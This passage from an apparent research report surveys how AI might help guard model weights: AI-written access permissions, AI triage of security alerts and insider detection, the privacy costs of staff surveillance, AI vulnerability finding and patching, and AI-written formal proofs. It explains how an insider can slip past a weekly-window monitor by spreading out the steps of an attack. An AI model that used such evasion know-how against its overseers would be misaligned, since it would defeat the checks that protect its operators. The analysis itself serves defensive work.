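This only works if the AI is good at the job. In a reply to *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, one reader guessed that the models of 2024 would "break things all the time" even when nobody was trying to fool them. Models have improved a lot since then, but there is little evidence of how well they do this kind of work. According to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Uses Claude for Its Own Incident Response*, Alex Palcuie, who works on the reliability of Anthropic's services, said in March 2026 that Claude was useful for analysing logs but not ready for some other operational tasks. A company would also want a few people who could step in when the AI failed. Those people would keep their access, so an attacker would have good reason to target their accounts.

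Another reader suggested a more modest version called a tool proxy, a program that offers staff a fixed menu of actions, such as restarting a service, so they do not need general access to the machine. Designing the menu takes engineers who know the system well, so companies usually build tool proxies only for especially sensitive or dangerous actions. AI could make them cheaper to build. Once people have checked a tool proxy, no AI has to judge each request.

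### Writing narrower permissions

A standard principle of computer security is that people and programs should be able to do only what their work requires. Companies fall short partly because detailed permissions are tedious to write. SELinux, a set of security tools for the Linux operating system, allows very precise permissions, but Shlegeris says hardly anyone outside the military uses it because it is so annoying to configure. Companies tend to prefer AppArmor, which is easier to use, though experts generally consider it less secure.

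An AI could read a description of a program and write the hundred or so lines of permissions the program needs. It could then run the program, find out which permission was missing, and try again until everything worked. People would still decide who should have access to what, and approve the result.

People will notice if the AI makes a permission too narrow, because something stops working, but they may not notice if it makes one too broad. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of an AI that is asked to let developers read project files and grants access to "project-\*" instead of "project-data/\*". The asterisk stands for any text, so the developers could also open a folder called "project-salaries". Permissions based on records of what a program has done can instead be too narrow. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) notes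 that this method misses any part of the program that did not run while the records were being made. A recovery procedure that staff use once a year might then fail when they need it.

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested how well a language model translates 372 access rules from English into code. When they gave Claude a single instruction for each rule, its code passed all of their automatic checks for 15.3 per cent of the rules. When they had the same model break each rule into parts, and then tested and corrected its code, the figure rose to 50.3 per cent.

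Most of the failures gave nobody extra access, because with the single instruction the model produced no usable code for 295 of the rules. For the 77 rules that both methods turned into code, the success rate was 74.0 per cent with the single instruction and 90.9 per cent with the longer method. The dangerous failures were rules that lost a condition, as when "the assigned nurse" became any nurse. Five of the 77 rules limited people to their own records. The single instruction dropped that limit from three of them and the longer method from none, but five rules are far too few to establish an error rate. The longer method's code also had to pass tests, but the same system had generated them, so a rule could pass without meaning what its author intended.

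The evidence is better for AI that advises a human administrator. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, gave 162 administrators four tasks involving rules on who may sign in to a company's systems, and showed a randomly chosen half of them an AI agent's suggestions. That group scored 48 per cent higher and took 43 per cent less time to reach the same accuracy. On the hardest task, spotting missing standard protections, the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so administrators with AI help still got much of it wrong. Microsoft ran the trial on its own product, with freelancers and a simulated small organisation. Sign-in rules are also only one part of controlling access to weights.

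### Investigating alerts

Most large companies already have software that raises an alert when someone logs in from an unusual place, for example, but they lack the time to find out what caused each alert. In the last of Shlegeris's mechanisms, an AI searches the logs and code relevant to an alert and decides whether there is an innocent explanation. People take over the cases it cannot explain and decide what to do about the employee. The AI may never look at activity that no detector has flagged, and if it wrongly closes an alert, probably nobody will look at it again.

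Security teams have adopted this mechanism more widely than the other three, though they started with something much simpler. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a field study of 45 analysts who had access to GPT-4 for ten months. They sent it 3,090 queries, about seven per person per month, most often to understand or write commands.

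Anthropic now has AI look at every alert first. *How Anthropic's cybersecurity team built a threat detection platform with Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system called CLUE, in which Claude searches the company's logs, code, documents and Slack messages for an explanation of the alert. Claude then labels the alert, for instance as a false alarm or as expected behaviour, and gives a confidence score. In one demonstration, the team asked CLUE whether three contractors had, in the previous two months, opened documents they should not have seen. Anthropic says this would normally take at least half a day, and CLUE did it in minutes.

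Anthropic says that the share of alerts that are false alarms has fallen from about a third to 7 per cent. It estimates that CLUE did 1,870 hours of manual work in 30 days, about as much as eight people working eight hours every day. The 7 per cent figure does not count real attacks that Claude dismissed. The team records when its analysts disagree with Claude, and says it is still working out how often each catches something the other would miss.

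Google's figures have the same gap. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026), in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, report that the company's AI agent has investigated over 5 million alerts and takes 60 seconds to do an analysis that typically takes a person 30 minutes. Analysts keep control of actions with serious consequences. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* notes that Google did not publish a false alarm rate or say how performance varies between customers. A faster investigation also doesn't necessarily save an analyst all of that time, because someone may still have to read and check the result. *From Hype to ROI* notes that most industry figures measure the time until an alert is dealt with, not the amount of work people put in.

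Tests with known answers are encouraging but small. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on 135 alerts, 80 of them false alarms and 55 real attacks. GPT-5 recognised nearly all the false alarms and did well on the real attacks. But a system that misjudged one false alarm in a hundred would have about a 45 per cent chance of getting all 80 right, so the test is too small to show whether a model could reliably clear 99 per cent of them. Real attacks also make up a far smaller share of the alerts that companies receive. In October 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* still described reliable first-level review of alerts by AI agents as "largely underexplored".

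### How well AI detects insiders

Much of the research on insiders uses CERT, a set of artificial company records that includes simulated insiders. In *RedChronos*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which language models vote on whether a log entry is malicious, and the votes of models that performed better in tests count for more. On one version of CERT, the system caught 98.7 per cent of malicious entries and wrongly flagged 2.2 per cent of normal ones. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.3 caught slightly more malicious entries but wrongly flagged 64 per cent of normal ones.

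Even the better result, 2.2 per cent, is far above 0.1 per cent. It would produce about 22,000 false alarms a day from the million commands in the earlier example. Performance in a real company may be worse, because the harmless activity in CERT is random and more predictable than what real employees do.

Li and colleagues also installed their system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, and say it cut the number of logs staff had to analyse by about 90 per cent. A cut of that size would leave people with 100 of 1,000 alarms, ten times as many as in the example. Engineers still check the system's work for errors, and specialists handle suspected state hackers and zero-days. In serious cases, the system can cut off an employee's access to the company network before anyone has looked at the evidence. Li and colleagues do not report how many real threats were among the logs that people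 no longer read.

Other tests suggest that models are better at detecting that something is wrong than at identifying who did it. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) hid four malicious log entries among 381 normal ones. Both models tested found all four, though the weaker one also flagged about a tenth of the normal entries. Flynt (2026), in *OrgForge-IT*, simulated 51 days at a company and gave ten models a harder problem, in which a malicious employee phones a colleague and, minutes later, someone signs in to the colleague's account from an unfamiliar device. All ten models connected the call with the sign-in, but only two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Devstral 2, identified the colleague as a victim. The other eight treated the colleague as a suspect, although the colleague had been working normally on their own device the same day.

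The models also differed in how many innocent people they flagged. In a period when nobody did anything wrong, most of them flagged one of 48 employees, while Llama 3.3 flagged 39. Six of the models with few false alarms got the same score as Llama 3.3 for their final verdicts, so a buyer who saw only that score would miss the difference. Flynt also shows how an insider could avoid an investigation by spreading out the steps of an attack. The malicious employee copies files on one day, compresses them on another and moves them out on a third. The system looks at one week at a time and investigates anyone with two warning signs, so steps that fall in different weeks may never trigger an investigation. The system did investigate this employee, whose behaviour was also suspicious in other ways, and every model then connected the steps.

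The most realistic test comes from Google, which has used a detector called Facade since 2018. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a specialised neural network, not a language model. The network represents each document or database by the people who have used it, and each employee by the people they work with. An employee gets a high score for opening something that people in their position would not normally open. The researchers trained the network without examples of real attacks by pairing one employee's actions with another's working relationships and teaching it to tell these artificial pairs from real ones.

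Google needs very few false alarms. Kantchelian and colleagues calculate that with 10 million events a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 10,000 false alerts a day, and analysts would soon begin to ignore them. They therefore combine each employee's actions over a week and rank the employees, so that analysts can investigate the few at the top.

To test this, 15 volunteers from Google's staff spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. One group sought AI research, including source code and model weights. The researchers found that analysts who investigated ten people a day would have caught three or four of the 15, assuming they recognised every attacker they investigated. This is impressive, because ten people a day is a tiny number in a workforce of more than 100,000. At least 11 volunteers would still have escaped this detector, but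 Google has others.

Facade also cannot detect someone who misuses files they use in their own job. This matters a great deal for AI companies, because a researcher who works with the weights every day has an ordinary reason to open them. The volunteers were mostly software engineers with an interest in security, and they did not try to take any data out of the company. Nobody appears to have published a test at an AI company in which skilled insiders tried to steal weights without alerting an AI monitor. The case for Shlegeris's mechanisms therefore rests on evidence that AI saves analysts time and on detection tests that were artificial or used less determined opponents.

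### Practical objections

Some of the people who replied to Shlegeris had run security systems and doubted that his measures would be easy to introduce. One objected that AI cannot review what a company does not record. Many organisations, for example, keep no record of which internet addresses their computers look up, because there are too many lookups to store. Recording every file that every program opens can slow a machine down or overwhelm the database. AI makes logs cheaper to review but does not remove the storage and processing needed to record them. A company could reduce this burden by starting with the servers that hold the weights and the computers that can reach them. Shlegeris thinks that companies like Google, which have already invested heavily in such systems, would have the least trouble.

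The same person pointed out that an operating system offers many ways to do the same thing. An employee who knows that the company monitors one command line can use another program. A company can respond by allowing only approved programs to run, as Anthropic does, or by removing direct access. Trust displacement is stronger than monitoring in this respect because it leaves the employee with only one route, so the company doesn't have to watch many.

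Redesigning people's jobs may be harder than any of the technical work. An AI can study what employees do and write permissions to match, but if an engineer habitually downloads whole datasets to a laptop, those permissions will allow it. Somebody has to work out how the engineer could do the same job with less access, and then persuade them to change. AI can propose alternatives and build the tools for them. Anthropic's team had a working prototype of CLUE within a day, which suggests that building such tools now takes much less effort. Someone with authority still has to decide to end the old way of working.

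Employees may refuse to accept these controls. Extra steps are annoying, and people who have never seen a theft may not think they are worth the trouble. Employees at an AI company can also threaten to leave for a competitor. The best answer in the replies is to make the secure way of working the convenient one. If asking an AI to do a task is quicker than doing it by hand, people will have a reason to give up their access, but monitoring offers them no such benefit.

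### The cost to staff privacy

One reader of Shlegeris's essay drew the more general conclusion that abundant AI labour makes near-total surveillance feasible. Employers have long been able to store their staff's messages, but could not afford to have someone read them all. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's security team gives news stories about the company to a version of ChatGPT with access to employees' Slack messages and emails. The model then suggests who might have leaked the information. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

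A tool like this does not distinguish a spy from an employee who tells a journalist about a safety problem. It might also discourage employees from criticising the company in their messages. In Flynt's simulation, a change in the tone of an employee's Slack messages counts as a warning sign, and passive-aggressive remarks are part of the evidence against one of the simulated insiders. Someone who is just unhappy at work could attract the same suspicion. A false accusation can damage a career, and eight of Flynt's ten models treated the victim of the crime as a suspect.

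Google has tried to make Facade less intrusive. The system uses records of who opened a document but not the document's contents, and it excludes personal accounts and private meetings. Kantchelian and colleagues check that it does not single out certain categories of employee, and Google explains the method to its staff. But the information these limits exclude is often what clears an innocent person. CLUE, for example, reads Slack partly to find out whether a suspicious change was planned maintenance.

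A company that mainly wants to protect its weights could have AI review every command on the few machines that can reach them. It would not need to read everyone's messages all the time, and could let the AI search an employee's messages only after a serious alert and with a second person's approval. This would catch fewer people who leak information by talking or writing to outsiders, but the weights, which take up terabytes, are too large to leak that way.

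## AI that finds and repairs software flaws

Zero-day flaws can let an attacker past even well-configured security controls. Shlegeris set aside the use of AI to find and repair such flaws, but several large programmes have since tried it. They have published far more results than anyone has on AI monitoring of staff.

### From a flaw to a protected computer

Finding a flaw does not protect anyone by itself. Someone has to confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is and tell the maintainers, the people who look after the software's code. The maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, are often volunteers. Someone then has to write a patch and test whether it closes the flaw without breaking anything else. Finally, the maintainers release a new version and users have to install it. By convention, whoever found the flaw keeps the details secret for 90 days, or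 until about 45 days after a patch comes out, so that users have time to update.

AI now helps with most of these steps, but some of them still depend heavily on people:

| Step | What AI can do | What still waits for people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Search a large program in hours | Little |
| Confirming | Demonstrate the flaw on a test copy | Deciding whether it is a security flaw or an ordinary bug |
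| Ranking | Suggest how serious it is | Correcting the suggestion, often downwards |
| Telling the maintainer | Write the report | Checking and reading the report |
| Writing a patch | Draft one, sometimes within an hour | Rewriting drafts that do not fit |
| Testing | Run tests and look for side effects | Approving the change |
| Releasing | Help to find versions that lack the patch | Preparing and publishing each version |
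| Installing | Help an operator to test the patch | Updating every affected device |

Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at the security company Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that AI can do in hours a security assessment that used to take several people six months. Theori sells such assessments, but test results have also improved quickly. Language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in a benchmark called CyberGym at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

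### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge to see whether AI could find and patch software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, describes the contest's final in August 2025 as the largest evaluation of autonomous systems for this work. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams entered systems that had to find the flaws, prove they were real and patch them. Because the organisers knew where the flaws were, they could count those that every system missed, which nobody can do for ordinary software.

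According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. A project that used only one of the systems would probably do less well. Some accounts give lower percentages because DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number.

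DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, which is easy to mistake for the price of repairing a flaw. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a "task" could be any success that earned points, such as proving that a flaw existed or assessing a bug report. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models. Dividing that by the planted flaws they patched gives a much higher figure:

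$359,000 ÷ 43 ≈ $8,300 per patched flaw

This overstates the cost of using a single system, since seven teams worked on the same flaws and some of the money paid for other results. The cost of a repair is probably between the two figures, and neither figure includes the time maintainers would spend checking the patch.

After the final, DARPA offered the teams up to $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, and DARPA had paid out $830,000. The teams first had to adapt their systems because real flaws differ from planted ones, and because maintainers need reports they can read, whereas the contest only required data for a scoring program.

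### Agents from Google and OpenAI

Google has built separate AI agents for finding and repairing flaws. Big Sleep looks for flaws that nobody has reported. In November 2024, Google announced that the agent had found one in SQLite before the affected code reached an official release. CodeMender, which Google introduced in October 2025, works out the cause of a flaw and writes a patch. Other language models then check that the software still does what it did before, and a developer decides whether to accept the change.

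Google DeepMind (2025) reported that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in its first six months, some to projects as large as 4.5 million lines of code. That averages only 12 a month, but a fix in a project's code is much closer to protecting users than an unconfirmed finding is.

Google has also connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that tests open-source programs by feeding them large numbers of unusual inputs. Google says the combined system aims to give maintainers a patch as well as a report. The company can speed up the whole process for its own browser, Chrome, from finding flaws to updating users. *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes using Google's Gemini models to find, rank and patch flaws, and delivering updates to users faster.

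There is less public evidence about OpenAI's work. The company launched a security agent called Aardvark in late 2025, according to TechInformed, and renamed it Codex Security in March 2026. The developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, have used Codex Security alongside tools from two other companies, AISLE and Zeropath. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, estimates in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) and related posts that the three tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months. Probably a dozen or more of these were security flaws. He does not say how many each tool found, so the figures do not show how OpenAI's agent compares with the others.

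### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. About 50 partners used it to search their own software, while Anthropic used it to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Accounts of Glasswing often mix the results of these two efforts.

TNW (2026), for example, says the project found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, so not all of them were in the most serious category. Anthropic did not publish how many the partners had confirmed or repaired. Among the partners, Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, reported finding 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and Mozilla reported finding and fixing 271 flaws in one version of its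 Firefox browser. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, had reported only 22 flaws from two weeks of work with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The open-source scans are easier to follow because Anthropic publishes a count for each stage. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November, covering Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

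| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without the same review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the 5,087 flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2 per cent of everything the models had flagged. The share of reported flaws patched was up from 6 per cent in May, when the Cloud Security Alliance counted 97 patched out of 1,596.

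The queue for human review has grown much faster. By early October, Anthropic had found just over 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, it had found almost 9,000 more but reviewed only a few hundred more. Even confirmed flaws may not be reported promptly. Some of the 6,009 duplicated earlier reports, but Anthropic says it has not reported many others because it lacks the capacity.

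VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts far fewer repairs, at 217, with only 15 added since early September. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that VulnCheck had counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. The figure of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. That wider count rose from 421 to 629 between early September and November. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it is right that flaws are being found faster than they are repaired. Anthropic recorded nearly 12,000 more possible flaws in the same two months.

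VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or maintainers may have repaired them in time. The figure is consistent with both explanations, so it is little help in judging Glasswing's value.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust results whose details it would not release. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that have not yet been fixed. Its ledger partly addresses the complaint by listing a digital fingerprint of each finding that the company has reported or plans to report. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether a finding is important, or even real.

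### Accurate reports that overload maintainers

The outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but curl's developers confirmed a far smaller share. They joined OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends reports to projects without human review, and in November 2026 received an email about 45 supposed security flaws. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The last report was the reverse of the truth, and the change it recommended would have created the flaw it described.

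Of the 45 reports, 41 (91 per cent) described a real problem in the code, but only five (11 per cent) described a security flaw. Much of the gap comes from differences in what people count. Anthropic's 94.2 per cent includes real flaws that a maintainer may decline to fix, for instance because an attacker could hardly ever reach the affected code. Stenberg asks whether a problem could hurt an actual user, and curl had recently raised its standard for calling something a security flaw. Curl is also unusually well tested, so an AI is likely to find more serious flaws elsewhere. But the 94.2 per cent does not apply to the roughly 31,600 unreviewed findings or show how many flaws are worth a maintainer's time.

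Claude is also poor at judging how serious flaws are. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's and maintainers' ratings of the same findings. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. If Claude rates nearly everything as urgent, its ratings do not help maintainers decide what to repair first.

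Maintainers used to complain mainly about AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Stenberg says these have practically disappeared from curl since spring 2026, and that the accurate reports are harder to deal with because he cannot ignore them. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. The team has to check each one and, if the flaw is real, write a patch, work out which versions are affected and draft a public notice. Stenberg was working about 50 hours a week before the increase, and he worried about his colleagues' health. AI also tends to make the reports far too long, which adds to the work.

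Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they need time to design patches. A high- or critical-severity flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. Delay is also risky, because somebody else may find the flaw in the meantime, and that person could equally well be an attacker. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, and Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

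Maintainers cannot put off the work indefinitely either. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic brings in an outside coordinator if they do not respond within 15 days, and publishes the flaw when the disclosure deadline passes. This pressures careless maintainers, but it may also leave a volunteer who is ill or overwhelmed with a public flaw and no patch.

### Patches that fail or never arrive

An AI can write a patch quickly, but a maintainer still has to understand it. Stenberg found that a few of the patches suggested by OSS Scanner were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often somebody had to analyse the report and write the fix. A patch that stops an attack by disabling a feature could pass a security test and still break software that depends on the feature. Maintainers have to deal with such mistakes long afterwards, so it is reasonable for them to insist on checking patches.

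A patch may also fail to reach some of the people who need it. Many projects keep several versions in use at once, and a developer has to copy the repair from the main code into each of them. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses "backport gaps", where the main code has the repair but a released version does not. These gaps used to be very hard to find and are now easy to find, presumably for attackers as well. Publishing a repair can also point attackers to the flaw, and InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such public clues into working attacks. Slow releases and updates are therefore becoming more dangerous.

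Software maintainers often can't control whether a repair is installed on the devices that need it. Curl has an estimated 30 billion installations, including in cars, printers and kitchen appliances. When curl's developers release a repair, the manufacturer of each device has to include it in an update, and the owner may have to install that update. Anthropic warns that its figure of 629 patched flaws does not mean that people have widely installed the patches.

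Power stations, hospitals and factories often run old or heavily customised equipment, so their operators struggle to test patches or cannot install them at all. The systems from DARPA's contest can help, because the teams built them to check whether a patch works. But Nighswander said that Theori had agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some other operators did not understand how the AI would work on their systems, some thought their own security staff were enough, and some could not get permission. Trail of Bits has made more progress by working with the US Department of Health and Human Services, healthcare providers and their suppliers to repair flaws in medical devices.

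### Attempts to relieve the bottleneck

Companies that own their code can patch flaws much faster than volunteers. Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. That is more than three times the number of Anthropic-reported flaws that open-source maintainers had patched by November. The two groups' flaws may not have been equally difficult to repair, but the comparison suggests that staff and ownership affect the speed of patching at least as much as the AI does.

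The simplest remedy for open-source projects is to pay people to work on them. Stenberg wants companies that use curl to buy support contracts so that more developers can share the work, but he doubts that many companies will. Anthropic has set up a Defender Advantage Fund with $35 million of credits for AI models. According to TNW, the grants will support patching, automated tools that other projects can copy, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. The credits may reduce the work on each patch, but they do not directly pay maintainers' salaries. The Open Source Security Foundation's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) argues for sustained investment in shared software, because the work continues after a particular set of flaws has been repaired.

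Scanning services can also let maintainers choose how many reports they receive. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This protects overloaded projects from more reports, but the projects with the fewest people, which may well have the most flaws, get the least help. Even curl, which asked to join, might leave if Anthropic keeps sending it such minor findings.

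Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, where outsiders can help assess them and check the patches. Attackers can read the reports too, and Stenberg admits they will have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the repair. He accepts this risk for these flaws because the team could not continue as before. Over 90 per cent of the reports curl received in the last few years would have fallen under this policy.

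It might be better to prevent flaws than to repair them one by one. Google DeepMind also designed CodeMender to rewrite existing code so that an entire class of flaws can no longer occur. Memory errors are an obvious target, because some programming languages prevent most of them automatically. But Stenberg calculates that such a language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81 security flaws that curl had confirmed so far in 2026, because the rest came from other kinds of mistakes. Other projects may have a different mix of flaws, and mathematical proofs can rule out some that a change of language cannot.

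### What this does for model weights

AI companies run their models on a great deal of software they did not write. The open-source projects that Anthropic scans support much of its own infrastructure, and its dashboard lists flaws in several layers that matter for protecting model weights. The lowest layer is the operating system, usually Linux, which controls what each program on a machine may do. Cloud software such as runc and Firecracker sits above it and keeps programs or customers on the same machine apart. A flaw in either layer could help an intruder move from an unimportant program to the files that hold the weights. Libraries such as OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic between machines, are another layer. Anthropic also uses Claude to review its own code and calls it "extremely effective" at securing the company's systems, but gives no figures.

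Repairing these layers makes it harder to assemble a chain of zero-days. Suppose that a state needs three flaws to reach the weights, and that AI has helped defenders to repair half of all such flaws. If the state has one flaw for each step, and the repairs are independent of each other, the chance that all three still work is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent

A well-prepared state would keep spare flaws. With two available for each step, the chance that at least one works is 75 per cent per step, and the chance that the whole chain works is about 42 per cent. The repairs would still help, but much less than in the first calculation.

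AI companies are better placed than most users to benefit from AI that finds and repairs software flaws. They control their own servers, so they do not have to wait for millions of owners to install an update. They can also patch their own copy of an open-source program before its maintainers release an official fix, although they would then have to maintain that copy themselves. Their main difficulty is likely to be updating busy machines without interrupting service.

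Several of the attack routes RAND identified do not require a software flaw. A bribed engineer can use permissions that work as intended, and a thief with physical access can remove a storage drive. Repairing flaws in Linux will not remove excess access that the company has given a contractor. As software gets harder to break into, these methods may become more attractive to a state that has the resources to use them.

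Scanning source code also cannot reveal whether someone altered a hardware component at the factory or during delivery. Servers depend on firmware, the software built into their components, and an AI company may have it only as binary code, which is meant for machines to read. AI models have done very well with source code, but binary code is much harder for them to analyse, so Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system to examine the firmware of medical devices.

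## AI that proves software correct

No matter how many flaws an AI finds in a program, the developers cannot tell whether it has found them all. In Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it*, Clark Barrett, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded a verification company, calls this the main difference between testing and proof. Testing can't cover every case. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod point out in *Escaping the Quicksand* (2026) that the number of possible inputs to a program that reads a megabyte of data has more than a million digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Formal verification covers all the inputs at once by reasoning about the program instead of running it.

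### A specification, a program, a proof and a checker

Computers usually number the positions in a list of n items from 0 to n − 1. If a function that looks up one item in the list reads position n, it gets whatever comes next in memory, which might be part of a password.

The specification states what must always be true: whatever position i someone asks for, the function reads only positions 0 to n − 1. The program might be:

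If i ≥ 0 and i < n, return the item at position i. Otherwise, return "no such item".

The proof has two cases. If i passes the program's test, it is a whole number that is at least 0 and less than n, so it is at most n − 1 and the program may read that position. If i fails the test, the program reads nothing. Every i either passes or fails, so the specification always holds. The checker is a separate program that accepts the proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules.

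If the programmer had typed i ≤ n by mistake, the proof would have to derive "i is at most n − 1" from "i is at most n". That does not follow, so the checker would reject the proof. Tests of a five-item list at positions 0, 4 and 9 would all give the right result, because the mistake shows only at position 5.

Proofs about real programs are much longer. If a loop goes through a list, for instance, the proof has to show that the first position is in range, and that whenever one position is in range, the next one the loop reads is too. This rules out reading outside the list, which is a memory error. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the obstacles to verification, attributes 70 per cent of security vulnerabilities to memory errors, though the share in curl is far lower.

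### Why the AI that writes the proof need not be trusted

Proofs that software is correct take experts a long time to write, but a computer can check them automatically. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs one of the best uses of language models. If the model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

People do not have to read the proofs either. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project in which AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about the messaging software Signal. To rely on the result, people do have to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and the properties to prove, which is one line for every 250 lines of proof.

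The trusted lines are harder to write for software than for mathematics. When Anthropic used Claude to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate tool compared the statement Claude had proved with one that mathematicians had already written, and confirmed that it was the right one. The theorem fits on one line, but saying exactly what a web browser should do is far harder, and usually nobody has written it down.

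### What people still have to trust

A proof about source code (the text that programmers write) does not rule out mistakes by the compiler, which translates that text into instructions for the processor. Researchers can avoid trusting the compiler by proving properties of the compiled program instead. They then need an exact description of what the processor does with each instruction, and this description can also be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers and AI agents verified xv6, a small kernel (the core of an operating system). The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor description that their proof relied on.

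A program also depends on supporting code that its proof may not cover. The blogger kirancodes tested a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language used for the proof (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). Sometimes the proof covers only a program's design. Category Labs found a bug in the design of a blockchain payment rule this way before anyone had written the code, and later had to prove separately that the code matched the design.

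The proof checker must also be correct. *Keel* (2026) presents a checker for the Linux kernel that its developers proved sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid proof. They tested it and an existing checker on about 64 million deliberately altered proofs. Keel never crashed, while the test exposed several bugs in the other checker. Errors in the specification are a greater worry than errors in the checker, because a good checker is small enough for experts to examine thoroughly and many projects can share it.

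### The Anthropic and Theorem project

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published the largest demonstration so far that AI can verify existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Lim, Tu and colleagues explain and criticise the method in *Pre-QED* (2026).

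Google's OSS-Fuzz service already tests each library with fuzz harnesses, small programs that call the library's functions. For the project, Anthropic and Theorem compiled each harness and its library into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design, and included checks that turn hidden memory errors into crashes. Their software then generated a specification automatically, so developers were not asked to write one. The specification is, in essence, that the program never crashes. Claude wrote the proof, and Rocq's proof checker accepted or rejected it.

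When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library and proved that the patched version met the specification. It found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes and that OSS-Fuzz would be unlikely to find. The work covered 239 harnesses and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) on the Russian technology site OpenNET.

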